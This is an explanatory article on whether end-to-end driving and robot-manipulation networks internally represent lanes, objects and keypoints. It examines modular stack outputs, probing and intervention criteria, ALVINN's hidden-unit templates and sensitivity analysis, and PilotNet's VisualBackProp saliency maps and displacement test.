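# Whether end-to-end driving and robot manipulation networks represent lanes, objects and keypoints internally

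## What a modular stack outputs, and what would count as representing it

Engineers use two broad designs to turn camera images into the movement of a car or robot arm. A modular stack splits the work into stages. Perception picks out the lanes, vehicles or graspable objects, prediction estimates where moving things will go, planning chooses a path, and control converts the path into steering, braking or joint motion. Each stage passes its result to the next in a fixed format that a person can read. An end-to-end policy is one neural network that maps the image to an action or a planned path, and engineers don't have to specify what passes between its layers. When such a policy moves a robot arm, roboticists call it a visuomotor policy.

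An end-to-end policy that drives well may have formed something very like a lane detector during training, or it may contain nothing that matches a lane line. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* that an engineer can trace a modular system's mistake to one module, such as a missed detection, while an end-to-end network offers few intermediate outputs to inspect. A network that formed lanes and objects internally would restore some of that traceability.

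### What the stages pass on

Stanley, the driverless car that won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, ran about thirty software modules arranged in six layers. Current stacks are built similarly. *Perception*, an interface page for the open-source driving stack Autoware, lists what the perception stage sends to planning. For each object, the stage sends an identifier, a probability that the object exists, a class such as car, bicycle or pedestrian, a pose (position and orientation), a velocity, an acceleration, a shape with dimensions (often a bounding box), and predicted paths with a confidence for each. It also sends the state of each traffic light and an occupancy grid, a map of small cells that gives the probability of an obstacle in each and marks cells the sensors cannot reach as unknown.

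Lane lines are missing from that list because Autoware takes its lanes from a stored map. Other systems detect them in the camera image. The automotive standards body ASAM defines a format for these detections in its *osi3::DetectedLaneBoundary Struct Reference* (2022). Each detected boundary is a list of points with an error estimate, a confidence between 0 and 1 and a colour, and a dashed line gets one point at the start and one at the end of every dash. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes a classical pipeline in which perception outputs the drivable area, the surface that the vehicle may occupy. In Autoware's *Planning*, the drivable area comes with a rough path, which later modules refine within that area. Control finally receives a trajectory, a sequence of positions with speeds and accelerations.

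A steering controller may receive very little information about the scene. *A study on Lane Keeping Assistance System based on steering torque control*, by Min, Shin and colleagues, described a Hyundai-Kia system in 2008 whose camera unit extracted three quantities: the car's distance from the line it should follow, its angle to that line, and the curvature of the road. Using these quantities, the controller kept the car within 30 cm either side of the line at about 80 km/h on a straight 1.2 km test section.

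In robot manipulation, the standard way to pick up and place a known object starts with its pose, which for a rigid object takes six numbers, three for position and three for orientation. Manuelli, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *kPAM*, used keypoints instead. A keypoint is a defined point on an object, such as the centre of a mug's base, that marks the same place across images and, in *kPAM*, across different mugs. One network separates the mug from the background and another locates its keypoints in three dimensions. An optimiser computes the motion that would bring those points to their targets, and a grasp planner picks the mug up. The researchers avoided pose because mugs differ in shape, so knowing a mug's pose and size relative to a template mug is not enough to hang it on a rack by its handle. A follow-up, *kPAM 2.0* (2021), describes pose as global and independent of the task, and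 keypoints as local and task-specific.

### Leaving the interfaces out

Fixed formats lose information because a planner that receives only a bounding box cannot recover what the box left out. Tampuu and colleagues give the example of a car hidden in darkness whose headlights reflect off other objects. A list of object locations omits that reflection, but a network with no prescribed intermediate format could pick it up.

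*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, defines end-to-end systems as those trained to optimise the mapping from driving inputs to a driving action or plan. It notes that many of these systems keep internal structure. Some still have components for mapping or object detection, which are coupled to the planner and trained with it. A network trained to output lanes can be expected to represent them internally. It is harder to determine whether a network does so when its only training targets were actions.

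Most of the older end-to-end networks are convolutional. A camera image is a grid of numbers, and a convolutional layer slides a small grid of learned weights, called a filter, across it. At each position, the layer multiplies the weights by the image numbers they cover and adds up the products. Each filter's sums, usually after a simple nonlinear step, form a new grid called a feature map, and the numbers in that grid are called activations. Activations change with every image, while the weights stay fixed after training. A filter with positive weights on its left half and negative weights on its right half gives large activations at vertical edges between light and dark. The next layer applies its filters to the previous layer's feature maps, so its activations depend on larger patches of the original image. The last layers are often fully connected, meaning that every output depends on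 every input.

The best-known claim about the inside of such a network comes from NVIDIA's *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016). The team trained a network with five convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and about 250,000 parameters to output 1/r, where r is the turning radius, so driving straight corresponds to zero. Training reduced the squared difference between this output and a human driver's steering. The team collected about 72 hours of driving and kept only the frames in which the driver stayed in a lane. On a typical trip in New Jersey, the network steered about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another.

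According to Bojarski and colleagues, a network trained only on steering angles formed "internal representations of the necessary processing steps", such as picking out road features that help with steering. As evidence, they showed feature maps from the first two layers, which traced the outline of an unpaved road but contained mostly noise for a forest scene with no road.

Two example images are weak evidence for such a broad claim. An edge filter would also trace the border of a dirt track and produce clutter among trees, whether or not later layers used the result in a road-specific way. The images show that the outline of the road is available early in the network, but not whether the steering depends on it. NVIDIA's later saliency maps address that question more directly. The team noted that nobody can cleanly separate the part of the network that extracts features from the part that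 acts as controller.

A year earlier, in *DeepDriving*, Chen, Seff and colleagues (2015) had doubted that steering labels were a strong enough signal to make a network find the relevant parts of an image. They trained a network on a racing game to map images straight to steering. It followed the lane easily after training on over 60,000 images from an empty track. When trained on over 80,000 images recorded in traffic, it showed some ability to avoid collisions, but its path was erratic and it often hit the car in front. They instead proposed training a network to predict 13 quantities chosen in advance, including the car's angle to the road and its distances to lane markings and other cars, and leaving the steering to a simple formula. The steering results are not direct evidence about internal variables, but they suggest that a network trained on steering labels may learn about the lane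 well before it learns about other vehicles.

### Decodable, explicit, used

"The network represents lanes" can mean several things, and much of the disagreement over such claims arises because people treat evidence for a weak meaning as evidence for a strong one. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word "represent". It distinguishes internal states that carry information, states that carry it in a usable format, and states that the system actually uses. These distinctions give three grades of representation for driving and robot networks.

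A quantity z in the scene, such as the distance to the left lane line, is *decodable* from one layer's activations h if a second model, fitted on some images, can predict z from h on new images. Decodability alone is a weak test of representation, because the camera image already contains the lane lines and a powerful enough model could find them there without the driving network. Decoding z from h shows that the layers up to that point have kept the information.

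Information is *explicit* when a simple reader suffices. Usually that means a linear one, which predicts z as a weighted sum of activations plus a constant; researchers call it a linear probe. Baker and colleagues give the retina as a contrast. Its signals contain the identity of an object in view, but only after much further processing can a linear reader pick that identity out. *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (2020) offers a measure of the difference. For a layer Z and a quantity Y,

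I_u(Z;Y) = H(Y) − L_CE

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before anyone reads the layer, and L_CE is the average prediction loss of a trained reader on test data. The result depends on the reader. It is a lower bound on the total information in the layer, so a weak reader can miss something that is there. A failed probe therefore rules out one format and does not prove absence.

Information is *used* when changing it inside the network changes the action in the way its meaning predicts. If a direction in the activations stands for the car's position in the lane, then shifting the activations as though the car were further left should make the network steer further right. Only an intervention of this kind, or a very well controlled change to the input, can show that information is used. A variable can be explicit without being used. Baker and colleagues cite a network that was trained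 only to categorise objects, yet a linear reader could recover the objects' pose from its middle layers.

A network may not use information that a probe can decode, and it may use information that a probe mostly misses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both results in vision transformers that had learned to count objects. These networks divide an image into patches and keep a list of numbers, called a token, for each patch. In the final layer, probes read the count from the object tokens with high accuracy, but replacing those tokens with tokens from another image did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the same replacement changed the answer, although probes found little count information there.

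A change in output is also limited evidence of what a component does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish causal relevance from causal role. Damaging almost any busy part of a steering network will change the steering, which shows that the part is relevant but not what its function is. Other parts may also compensate for the damage and hide an effect. The researchers propose stating in advance what the component is supposed to do, then checking which downstream quantities change, in which direction, and which stay the same. For example, changing a lane-position variable should change the steering but not the response to a traffic light.

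None of the three grades establishes where a representation came from. A network may inherit object features from a pretrained backbone, an image network trained earlier on other data. It may also have received auxiliary supervision, which means extra training targets such as depth or maps. *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a method that uses segmentation and object detection to guide the training of six end-to-end driving models and removes both when the models drive. Objects decoded from such a model would not be evidence that learning to drive produces them. To attribute a representation to action training, a researcher has to compare the trained policy with the same network before action training, or with one trained without the pretrained backbone or auxiliary supervision.

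### Two lane lines or one number

Suppose a car is at position zero and distances to the left are positive. The left lane line is at +1.6 m and the right one is at −2.0 m, so the centre of the lane is at −0.2 m and the car is 20 cm too far left. If the lines were at +1.7 m and −2.1 m instead, the lane would be 3.8 m wide rather than 3.6 m, but its centre would still be at −0.2 m.

A steering law that needs only lateral offset, heading error and road curvature gives the same command in both cases. Real controllers work this way. In MathWorks' *Lane Keeping Assist with Lane Detection*, an example design for engineers, the software shifts both detected boundaries 1.8 m towards the middle and takes their average, weighted by detection strength. The first pair of lines becomes −0.2 and −0.2. The second becomes −0.1 and −0.3, which also averages to −0.2 if the weights are equal. The controller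 receives this offset, the relative angle, the curvature ahead and the car's speed, but not the lane width, even though this modular system has a lane detector.

So a network could steer well while representing one number instead of the two lines a lane detector would output. It need not get that number from lane markings, since the NVIDIA car also drove on roads without them. NVIDIA added training images that showed the car shifted or rotated, each labeled with the steering that would bring it back within two seconds. Those labels depend on the car's offset and heading, so this procedure doesn't reward the network for representing lane width.

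A sharper test is whether a probe can recover the lane's width as well as its centre. If l and r are the positions of the left and right lines, the centre is c = (l + r)/2 and the width is w = l − r, so l = c + w/2 and r = c − w/2. Infinitely many pairs of lines share the same centre, so a probe has to recover both c and w to determine the lines. Width correlates with road type, so a probe could guess it fairly well from a network that only distinguishes motorways from village roads. Varying the width while keeping the rest of the scene the same removes that shortcut.

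Some steering laws do depend on width, though, so what a network can discard depends on the behaviour it has to produce. The formula of Chen and colleagues divides the distance from the centre by the width of the road. On a one-lane road, with the car pointing straight along it, the wider lane in the example would call for about 5% less correction.

The same is true of robot manipulation. *Dex-Net 3.0* (Mahler, Matl and colleagues, 2017) describes a suction grasp by a target point and an approach direction. Its system scored candidate grasps from a depth camera's point cloud without first estimating the object's pose, and it lifted 98% of simple novel objects, 82% of more complex ones and 58% of a deliberately difficult set. The same grasp still works if a box is rotated about the suction cup's axis, so a policy that only lifts boxes doesn't need to represent that rotation. Similarly, the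 two keypoints that Manuelli and colleagues used for standing a mug upright lie on the mug's axis, so they don't determine where the handle points. That direction does matter for hanging the mug up. A visuomotor policy that succeeds at lifting may therefore represent a contact point but no object pose, and a fair test for pose would check whether the policy represents the rotation that doesn't affect its task.

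### The case for expecting lanes anyway

Training on actions could still plausibly produce familiar variables. The NVIDIA data covered highways, residential streets, tunnels, snow, fog and night. At ten frames a second, 72 hours comes to about 2.6 million frames before selection, roughly ten times the number of parameters in the network. Learning a separate rule for each kind of scene would use many of those parameters. The network may fit the data with the fewest parameters by reducing every scene to a few quantities, such as where the lane is and which way it bends, and steering from those.

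Theorists have formalized related arguments, which *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) traces back to the 1970 good-regulator theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that any agent able to keep its losses low under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. The proof reconstructs this model from the agent's choices, so it doesn't guarantee that a linear probe could find a lane variable in some layer. *General agents contain world models* (2025) adds an exception for optimal agents that look only one step ahead, which need not learn how the world moves from state to state. A network that copies a driver's steering from single frames seems closer to that exception than to the general rule.

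Experiments with many tasks give more direct evidence about format. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) reports that recurrent networks trained on several tasks at once learned to represent the underlying variables in linearly decodable form, provided that the tasks together depended on all of the variables. The decoder worked even in regions of the state space where it had not been fitted. Lane following alone does not depend on lane width, but overtaking a cyclist or squeezing past a parked lorry does. A policy trained on those manoeuvres is therefore a better place to look for two separate lane lines than one trained only to stay in the middle of the lane.

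## Reading the weights and activations of small driving networks

The most direct way to check whether a steering network has formed a lane detector is to look at what each of its units responds to. This works best on a small network. A well-documented example is ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University to steer a converted Chevrolet van. Pomerleau's 1988 paper *ALVINN* describes a first version with 29 hidden units, the units between input and output. It took a 30 by 32 pixel camera image and a coarse laser range image as input, and had 45 outputs for steering directions. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990) describes a smaller version with one input image, five hidden units and 30 outputs. The version in Pomerleau's thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*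 (1992), has four hidden units. Waibel's lecture slides, also titled *ALVINN*, list 3,994 weights for this version, about a sixtieth of the number in NVIDIA's 2016 network.

The 1988 network learned from 1,200 simulated road images, while the later ones learned in about five minutes from a person driving the van. Software shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, showing the road as if the van were elsewhere on it, and adjusted the steering target for each. Steering was the only training signal, and nobody labeled the road edges or painted lines in the images.

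### A hidden unit as a template

Each hidden unit has one weight for every pixel, so Pomerleau could print a unit's 960 weights as a picture with the same layout as the camera image. Pixel values run from −1 for the darkest to +1 for the brightest. The unit's activation is

h = tanh(Σ wᵢxᵢ + b)

where xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, wᵢ is the weight on that pixel, b is a constant, and tanh squeezes the total into the range from −1 to +1. The total is high when bright pixels fall on positive weights and dark pixels on negative ones. In other words, the unit responds most to images that resemble the picture of its weights, which is why people read such a picture as a template.

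The unit also has 30 output weights, one for each steering direction from sharp left to sharp right. It adds h times the weight vⱼ to the total for direction j, so a positive vⱼ raises that total when h is positive and lowers it when h is negative. Training pushed the outputs towards a hill of activation centred on the correct direction, with a height of exp(−d²/10) at a distance of d output units from the centre. On the road, software fitted a hill of the same shape to the outputs and steered in the direction at its peak.

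The easiest unit to read came from a network trained on roads of one fixed width. Its positive weights formed a road-shaped patch on the left of the image, and its output weights favoured a sharp left turn, which would bring the van back to the middle. But Pomerleau also found some negative weights inside the patch, so the unit depended more on the borders of the road than on its interior. The unit also responded slightly to a road just right of centre, weakly favouring a slight right turn.

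Another unit from this kind of network responded to a road slightly left or right of centre, and it contributed to both a slight left turn and a slight right turn. The steering direction therefore also depends on the other hidden units. Pomerleau reported that units matching one, two or three road positions were the most common kind when the training roads had a fixed width. Such a network represents the road's position across the activations of all its hidden units rather than in a single unit.

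The 1988 paper also shows that a network may not need an input even when its weights for that input are easy to interpret. The unit's laser weights were consistent with its camera weights, since obstacles at the sides raised its activation and obstacles where its template placed the road lowered it. But when Pomerleau gave the network a constant, obstacle-free laser image, its driving did not get noticeably worse, so it could follow the road without the laser information.

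### How training changes the templates

Pomerleau's main finding in 1988 was that the network's internal representation depended "dramatically" on the training set. When the simulated roads varied widely in width, he found a unit that responded only to the left edge of the road. It supported a broad range of steering directions, because the correct direction for a given left edge depends on the road's width. Units that responded to the right edge would narrow that range.

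ALVINN came closest to a lane detector's output by representing the left and right road edges separately. The lane-offset example explains why it would do this. If every road has the same width, the network can find the centre from one edge, but if widths vary, it needs both. The evidence is thin, though, because the paper and the thesis both show a left-edge unit, but neither shows a matching right-edge unit. Pomerleau also called the left-edge unit's large weights on the rightmost column of pixels "puzzling".

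A network trained on a lined two-lane highway learned yet another set of templates. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* shows the weights of all five hidden units at four points during training. Diagonal bands emerged from the random starting weights, and Pomerleau interpreted them as detectors for the yellow centre line and the white line at the right edge.

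A network can also learn to steer by something other than the road. Pomerleau trained one on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side. It drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side when driving back with the ditch on its left. Its hidden units relied heavily on the ditch and only weakly on the road.

A highway network in Pomerleau's thesis had a similar fault. Grass had bordered the left side of the road throughout training, and the largest weights were on the upper corners of the image, where the grass appeared. On 32 test images with a guardrail in place of the grass, the average steering error was more than double the error on the whole test set. Pomerleau retrained the network on the same images with artificial patches added, mostly near the upper corners. The corner weights shrank, the hidden units responded mainly to the left lane line, and guardrails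 no longer made a significant difference to the steering error. The longest drive without human help rose from about 4 miles to 21.2.

This is stronger evidence than a weight diagram alone, because changing the feature identified from the weights disrupted the steering. It also shows that two networks trained on the same stretch of highway can steer by different features, one by the grass and the other by a lane line.

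The output format also affects what the hidden units represent. Pomerleau trained networks on the same 100 images of a single-lane road with different ways of encoding the steering direction. With the 30-output hill, individual hidden units supported fairly specific directions. With a single output number, all four hidden units became versions of one left-or-right detector, with two nearly identical and the other two their negatives. Steering error on new images was 59% higher than with the hill. NVIDIA's network also outputs a single number, but its extra layers leave room for more varied features before the final step.

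Pomerleau found that a version of ALVINN with no hidden units, which computes each output directly from a weighted sum of pixels, could steer reasonably accurately on single-lane roads. It did worse on multi-lane highways, where it had to pick out thin painted lines and ignore other features. Competent steering on a simple road is therefore poor evidence that a network has an intermediate representation of the road.

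In one experiment, training on steering reproduced a step that an engineer had designed. Pomerleau normally converted colour images to a single brightness image with a formula that emphasised blue, which separates paved road from grass and reduces shadows. He then removed the formula and let the network learn one weight for each colour, shared by all pixels. It learned a strong positive weight for blue and negative weights for red and green, closely approximating his formula. These three weights need little interpretation, but they form only a colour filter, which is much simpler than a representation of a lane boundary.

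The templates depend on how the training road looked, whereas a lane detector outputs a boundary position that means the same thing on a bare road and a snowy one. ALVINN networks trained without snow could not drive in it, because snow made the road darker than its surroundings instead of brighter. A single network could handle both conditions if its training images included both. The 21.2-mile run ended when the width of the road changed significantly.

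### Measuring what a unit contributes

Many hidden units are harder to interpret than the ones above. Pomerleau included an example that he called "more typical, less obvious", whose weights clearly formed a pattern but did not show how the unit helped the van follow the road. He developed hidden unit sensitivity analysis to interpret such units. The method is also the subject of a conference paper by Pomerleau and Touretzky (1993), *Understanding Neural Network Internal Representations through Hidden Unit Sensitivity Analysis*.

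In Pomerleau's thesis the method starts with a set of images in which the position and heading of the road change step by step. For each image p, Pomerleau recorded the unit's activation h(p) and looked up v(p), the unit's weight to the output for the correct steering direction. Their product,

c(p) = h(p) · v(p)

is the unit's contribution to the correct answer. ALVINN has only one hidden layer, so nothing further along can compensate for a missing unit. Setting the unit to zero would change the total reaching that output by exactly c(p).

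The less obvious unit contributed to left turns, as expected from its weights. It also contributed to driving straight ahead, which was hard to see in the diagram. On images where the correct output was straight ahead, the unit's activation and its weight to that output were both negative, so their product was positive.

In another network, only two of the four hidden units raised the correct output. The other two lowered it for almost every road position, but Pomerleau found that they also supplied much of the suppression of a wrong output 15 places away, particularly on shallow turns. Their activations alone would not have revealed this, since one of them responded to a wide range of roads.

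The analysis also exposed faults that were hard to see in the weights. Pomerleau trained one network on a road with no left turns, without the shifted and rotated images. The problem was barely visible in its weight diagram, but the network strongly suppressed the correct output whenever it needed to turn left.

The ridges and valleys in the resulting plots, the most informative detail for a claim about lanes, ran diagonally across the axes for position and heading. Pomerleau's explanation was that a centred road heading left and a road on the left heading straight call for the same steering. Part of the pattern comes from the method itself, which looks up the weight to the correct steering output. But to the extent that the activations follow the same diagonal, the unit combines position and heading into one quantity close to the steering command, whereas the lane-keeping systems in the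 previous section receive the two separately. Sensitivity analysis thus gives good evidence that ALVINN uses its hidden units, but weaker evidence that any of them represents a property of the road.

The method shows only how a unit responds to what the researcher chooses to vary. Pomerleau varied position and heading, so the plots cannot show how a unit responds to lane width or to another car. He noted that other tasks might not have such convenient continuous dimensions to vary.

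### Feature maps in a larger network

The weights of a convolutional network are much harder to read as templates. A filter in the second layer takes the first layer's feature maps as input, so its weights don't resemble anything in the scene. Bojarski and colleagues at NVIDIA therefore printed the network's activations for two pictures, one of an unpaved road and one of a forest.

"End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars" takes the noise in the feature maps for a forest image to mean that the network "finds no useful information in this image". In the maps for an image of an unpaved road, the road's outline is visible, and the paper concludes that the network learned to detect useful road features with steering angles as its only training signal.

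No unit in either of these layers can respond to a whole road. Both layers use 5-by-5 filters that move two positions at a time, so a unit in the second layer depends on a patch of just 13 by 13 pixels in an image 200 pixels wide and 66 high. Each unit responds to a fragment of texture or border, and a person looking at the map joins the fragments into an outline. An ALVINN hidden unit, by contrast, receives the entire image, so it can be a template for a road.

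NVIDIA showed no pictures from the same network before training, and filters with random weights also tend to respond differently on the two sides of a border. The forest picture is a poor substitute for that comparison because the forest differs from the dirt road in almost every respect. A closer test would change only the road, by removing or moving it, as Pomerleau did when he varied the road's position in small steps. NVIDIA's researchers listed better visualization of the network's internal processing as future work.

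Inspecting more units would not necessarily solve the problem. Shultz and Elman observed in 1993 that weight diagrams occasionally give insights, but that their most notable features are often their complexity and how much they vary between networks that have learned the same task. Pomerleau tried networks with up to 70 hidden units and found that those with more than four developed redundant units, with identical responses and effects on the output. Removing one of a group of duplicates may change little, even if the group is essential.

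In large networks, a single unit may also mix several meanings, and the units that are easy to read can be a misleading sample. Researchers at DeepMind (2018) deleted single neurons and groups of neurons from image-recognition networks and measured the loss in performance. Neurons with an obvious meaning, such as those that respond only to cats, were no more important than neurons whose activity was hard to interpret. A researcher who searches a large driving network for a unit that responds to lane lines may well find one, even if the car's steering hardly depends on it.

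## Saliency maps and the PilotNet displacement test

A saliency map is meant to show which parts of an image influence a network's output. Printed feature maps show everything the early layers respond to, whether or not it affects the steering. NVIDIA's engineers developed a saliency method fast enough to run live in their test car, then checked it by moving pieces of the image sideways and measuring how the steering changed. This test is much stronger evidence than the feature maps of a dirt road and a forest, but it supports a narrower claim than the one NVIDIA drew from it.

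### PilotNet and its training images

PilotNet is NVIDIA's later name for the steering network it described in 2016. The camera image enters as three planes, one for brightness and two for colour, and a fixed layer normalises the values. The first three of the five convolutional layers use 5-by-5 filters that move two positions at a time, and the last two use 3-by-3 filters that move one position at a time. The five layers reduce the 200-by-66 image to a strip 18 cells wide and one cell high. Each cell depends on a patch of the image 61 pixels square, almost the image's full height. Three fully connected layers turn the strip into the steering output.

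NVIDIA added shifted and rotated images to PilotNet's training data. This matters for the displacement test because the network trained on many images in which the road had moved sideways and the correct steering had changed to match. The data-collection car carried three cameras, and the left and right ones supplied off-centre views. Software made the remaining shifts, and all the rotations, by warping the image from the nearest camera as if everything below the horizon were flat ground and everything above it were infinitely far away. Bojarski and colleagues drew the size of each shift and rotation from a normal distribution with twice the spread they had measured in human drivers.

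### How VisualBackProp makes a mask

Deep feature maps should contain mostly relevant information, but they are coarse. Shallow ones are sharp but full of irrelevant detail. Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, combined the two in a procedure that works backwards from the last convolutional layer:

1. Average all the feature maps in each layer, cell by cell, using the activations after the step that sets negative values to zero. This leaves one map per layer.
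2. Enlarge the last layer's averaged map to the size of the map below it, by spreading each value over the cells its filter covered.
3. Multiply the enlarged map, cell by cell, by the averaged map of the layer below.
4. Enlarge the product and multiply again, layer by layer, until the result is as large as the input image. Then rescale it to run from 0 to 1.

In a network with two layers and an image one row high, the top map might be [0, 1] and the lower map [3, 1, 2, 0]. If each top cell covers two lower cells, the enlarged top map is [0, 0, 1, 1]. Multiplying this by the lower map cell by cell gives [0, 0, 2, 0], which is nonzero only where both layers are active. The strongest lower activation, 3, is lost because the top layer is inactive above it, and the last cell is zero because the lower layer is inactive there.

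Computing one mask took 2.0 milliseconds on a laptop graphics chip. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older method that passes the network's output back through the layers and divides it among the pixels, took 24.6 milliseconds. The two methods gave very similar pictures. Bojarski and colleagues saw this as support for their method, but acknowledged that no standard measure of such pictures existed.

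The four steps start at the last convolutional layer, so they use neither the steering output nor the three fully connected layers that compute it from the features. If the steering in the small example were 5 times the first top cell plus 0 times the second, the second cell would have no effect on the steering, but the mask would still mark the spot beneath it. Similarly, reversing the sign of every weight and constant in PilotNet's final layer would make the car steer left where it used to steer right, but it wouldn't change the mask.

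Kobayashi and Enomoto (2021) made the same criticism in *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset*, where they trained an electric wheelchair to drive a course and stop at a sign. They extended the method through the fully connected layers by following only the top 10% of the weights in each layer. Their version picked out the stop sign.

NVIDIA's mathematical justification does not fill this gap. It defines the contribution of a pixel X by following every path P from that pixel to the last convolutional layer:

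φ(X) = γ(X) · Σ_P Π_e [ w_e · a_e / (a_e + b_e) ]

Here γ(X) is the pixel's value, and e runs over the connections on the path. Each connection has a weight w_e and leads to a unit with activation a_e and threshold b_e. VisualBackProp computes a simpler quantity,

φ_VBP(X) = c · γ(X) · Σ_P Π_e a_e

where c is a constant. Bojarski and colleagues argue that the two are close when filters are small, because few paths then start from each pixel. But the simpler formula omits the weights, and weights can be negative. If a pixel raises a top unit along one path and lowers it equally along another, its true contribution is zero, while VisualBackProp adds the two paths together. Both formulas also stop at the last convolutional layer, so neither measures a contribution to steering.

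### Lane lines, parked cars and grass

Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning*, applied the method to PilotNet. On a street with painted lanes, the mask highlighted the solid and dashed lines and the bases of the cars, but not a nearly horizontal crosswalk line. On a street without markings, it highlighted the parked cars along the side. On a third road, it highlighted the grass at the edge. During a drive, it also highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle, a type the team believed had never appeared in the training data. The team concluded that "PilotNet indeed learns to recognize relevant objects on the road".

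The crosswalk's absence is the most informative detail in these pictures. A general-purpose edge detector would mark a crosswalk line as readily as a lane line, so the convolutional layers seem to have learned to favour some edges over others. *VisualBackProp* contains similar evidence from two other steering networks, each with ten convolutional layers, trained on 190,000 frames of public driving data from the online school Udacity. Masks for one image, taken at six points in training between 0.1 and 32 epochs (passes through the training data), show the lane markings emerging gradually. Those networks' masks also left out horizontal road markings. Steering angles were the only training signal, so the preference for lines that run along the road probably came from learning to steer.

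Other saliency maps fit the lane-detector explanation less well. In one Udacity scene, the mask highlighted other cars and not the lane markings. In a pair of consecutive frames, the left marking faded out, the highlighting moved to the right marking, and the steering error jumped from −2.65 to +3.21 degrees. A detector that located both lines and passed on a stable lane centre shouldn't produce such a jump. In *Deep Steering*, Chi and Mu (2017) applied a variant of the method to their own network and found highlights on lane markings, on nearby vehicles and, in one scene, on the silhouette of a valley. The valley might help to predict a bend or might only be a strong edge, and they offered only pictures, which can't establish which explanation is right.

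The masks are even weaker evidence that PilotNet represents objects. A highlighted car shows only that activations were high there, which doesn't require the network to have a category "car". The first step of the method averages all the feature maps in a layer, which erases which filters responded. In the small example, the surviving 2 could come from a filter for tyres or from a filter for any dark patch against a lighter road. The construction vehicle makes the simpler explanation more plausible, since PilotNet had apparently had no chance to learn that kind of vehicle as such. On the unmarked street, the parked cars marked where the drivable surface ends, as the grass did on the third road. A network that treated paint, grass and parked cars alike as "edge of the road" would produce all three masks with something close to a drivable-area boundary and no object detector.

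### Moving the highlighted pixels

To test the saliency maps, NVIDIA's team split each image into two classes of pixels. Class 1 contained every pixel where the mask exceeded a threshold, plus a 30-pixel margin, which they chose by trial to allow for the wide patches that the higher layers cover. Class 2 contained all the other pixels. They then made altered images by moving only class 1, only class 2, or everything sideways. They ran PilotNet on these images and plotted the median change in its steering output over 200 images against the size of the shift, to the left and to the right.

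Moving the highlighted regions changed the steering in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as moving the entire image did. Moving only the background had a much smaller effect. Bojarski and colleagues took this to confirm that the method finds the image regions that matter most for steering.

The displacement test intervened on the input, with its prediction stated in advance. It largely fixes the main weakness of the masks, which is that VisualBackProp ignores the fully connected layers. The test runs the complete network and measures the steering, so moving what the mask highlighted would have had little effect if those layers had discarded it. The result is therefore good evidence that PilotNet steers mostly by the position of things inside the highlighted regions rather than by the rest of the image.

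It is less clear that the result is due to the mask's choice of pixels. The team did not report the effect of moving a random region of the same area, or a fixed region such as the lower middle of the image, where the road usually is. This omission is serious because of the 30-pixel margin. If the margin applies to the 200-by-66 image that the network receives, a single highlighted pixel grows into a patch about 61 pixels across, nearly the height of the image, and a few lane markings could cover most of the road. The team did not report the share of the image in class 1, so a reader cannot tell whether the background had little effect because it was irrelevant or because there was little of it left. Some recent work does include such controls. *READ* (2026), on attribution maps for video models, compares its maps with controls that ignore the video's content.

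PilotNet's training also makes the result less surprising. Rotating a car shifts the whole camera image sideways, roughly as the whole-image condition did. Moving a car sideways shifts the nearby road much more than the distant scenery, and NVIDIA's warp left everything above the horizon in place. Shifting the road against a fixed background therefore crudely reproduces training images that were labeled with corrected steering. Any network that had learned this task would respond to the shift, whatever it represented internally. Pomerleau's version of ALVINN without hidden units would probably respond too, even though it has no intermediate layer that could represent a lane.

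The test also cannot show whether a network represents both lane lines or only the lane centre. In the earlier example, the lane lines are at +1.6 m and −2.0 m. Shifting everything highlighted 0.3 m to the left puts them at +1.9 m and −1.7 m, which moves the lane centre from −0.2 m to +0.1 m but leaves the lane 3.6 m wide. Both kinds of network would change their steering in the same way. Moving the lines apart by equal amounts would change the width but not the centre, and moving one line at a time would show how much each affects the steering. NVIDIA moved all the highlighted pixels together, so it never tested lines, cars and grass separately. The result is also a median over 200 images, so if lane markings dominated most of them, it would look the same whether or not the highlighted cars had any effect.

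A further difficulty is that cutting out a region of an image and sliding it sideways creates seams that no camera would record. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, warns that the results of such tests depend on choices such as how large the altered pieces are and what replaces them. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) adds that the usual tests, which remove or restore the highest-ranked pixels step by step, show that those pixels control the output, but not that the network processes the altered image by the same internal computation as the original. Likewise, the displacement test connects a region of the image to the steering but does not show what the layers between them compute.

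### Saliency maps of random networks

A year after the displacement test, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a map can look sensible and still be misleading. They proposed one check that replaces a network's learned weights with random ones and another that trains a network on shuffled labels. A map meant to explain what a network learned should change a great deal in both cases. They ran the checks on image classifiers, including Inception v3, a large network trained on the photo collection ImageNet. They randomised Inception v3's weights in 17 stages, from the output down.

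Plain gradient maps, which measure how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly, passed the randomisation test. Grad-CAM, which weights the last convolutional layer's feature maps by their influence on the output, also passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values during the backward pass, produced almost the same map however much of the network was random. Integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input gave mixed results. In their maps, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several stages of randomisation, although the pattern of positive and negative values lost its correlation with the original almost at once.

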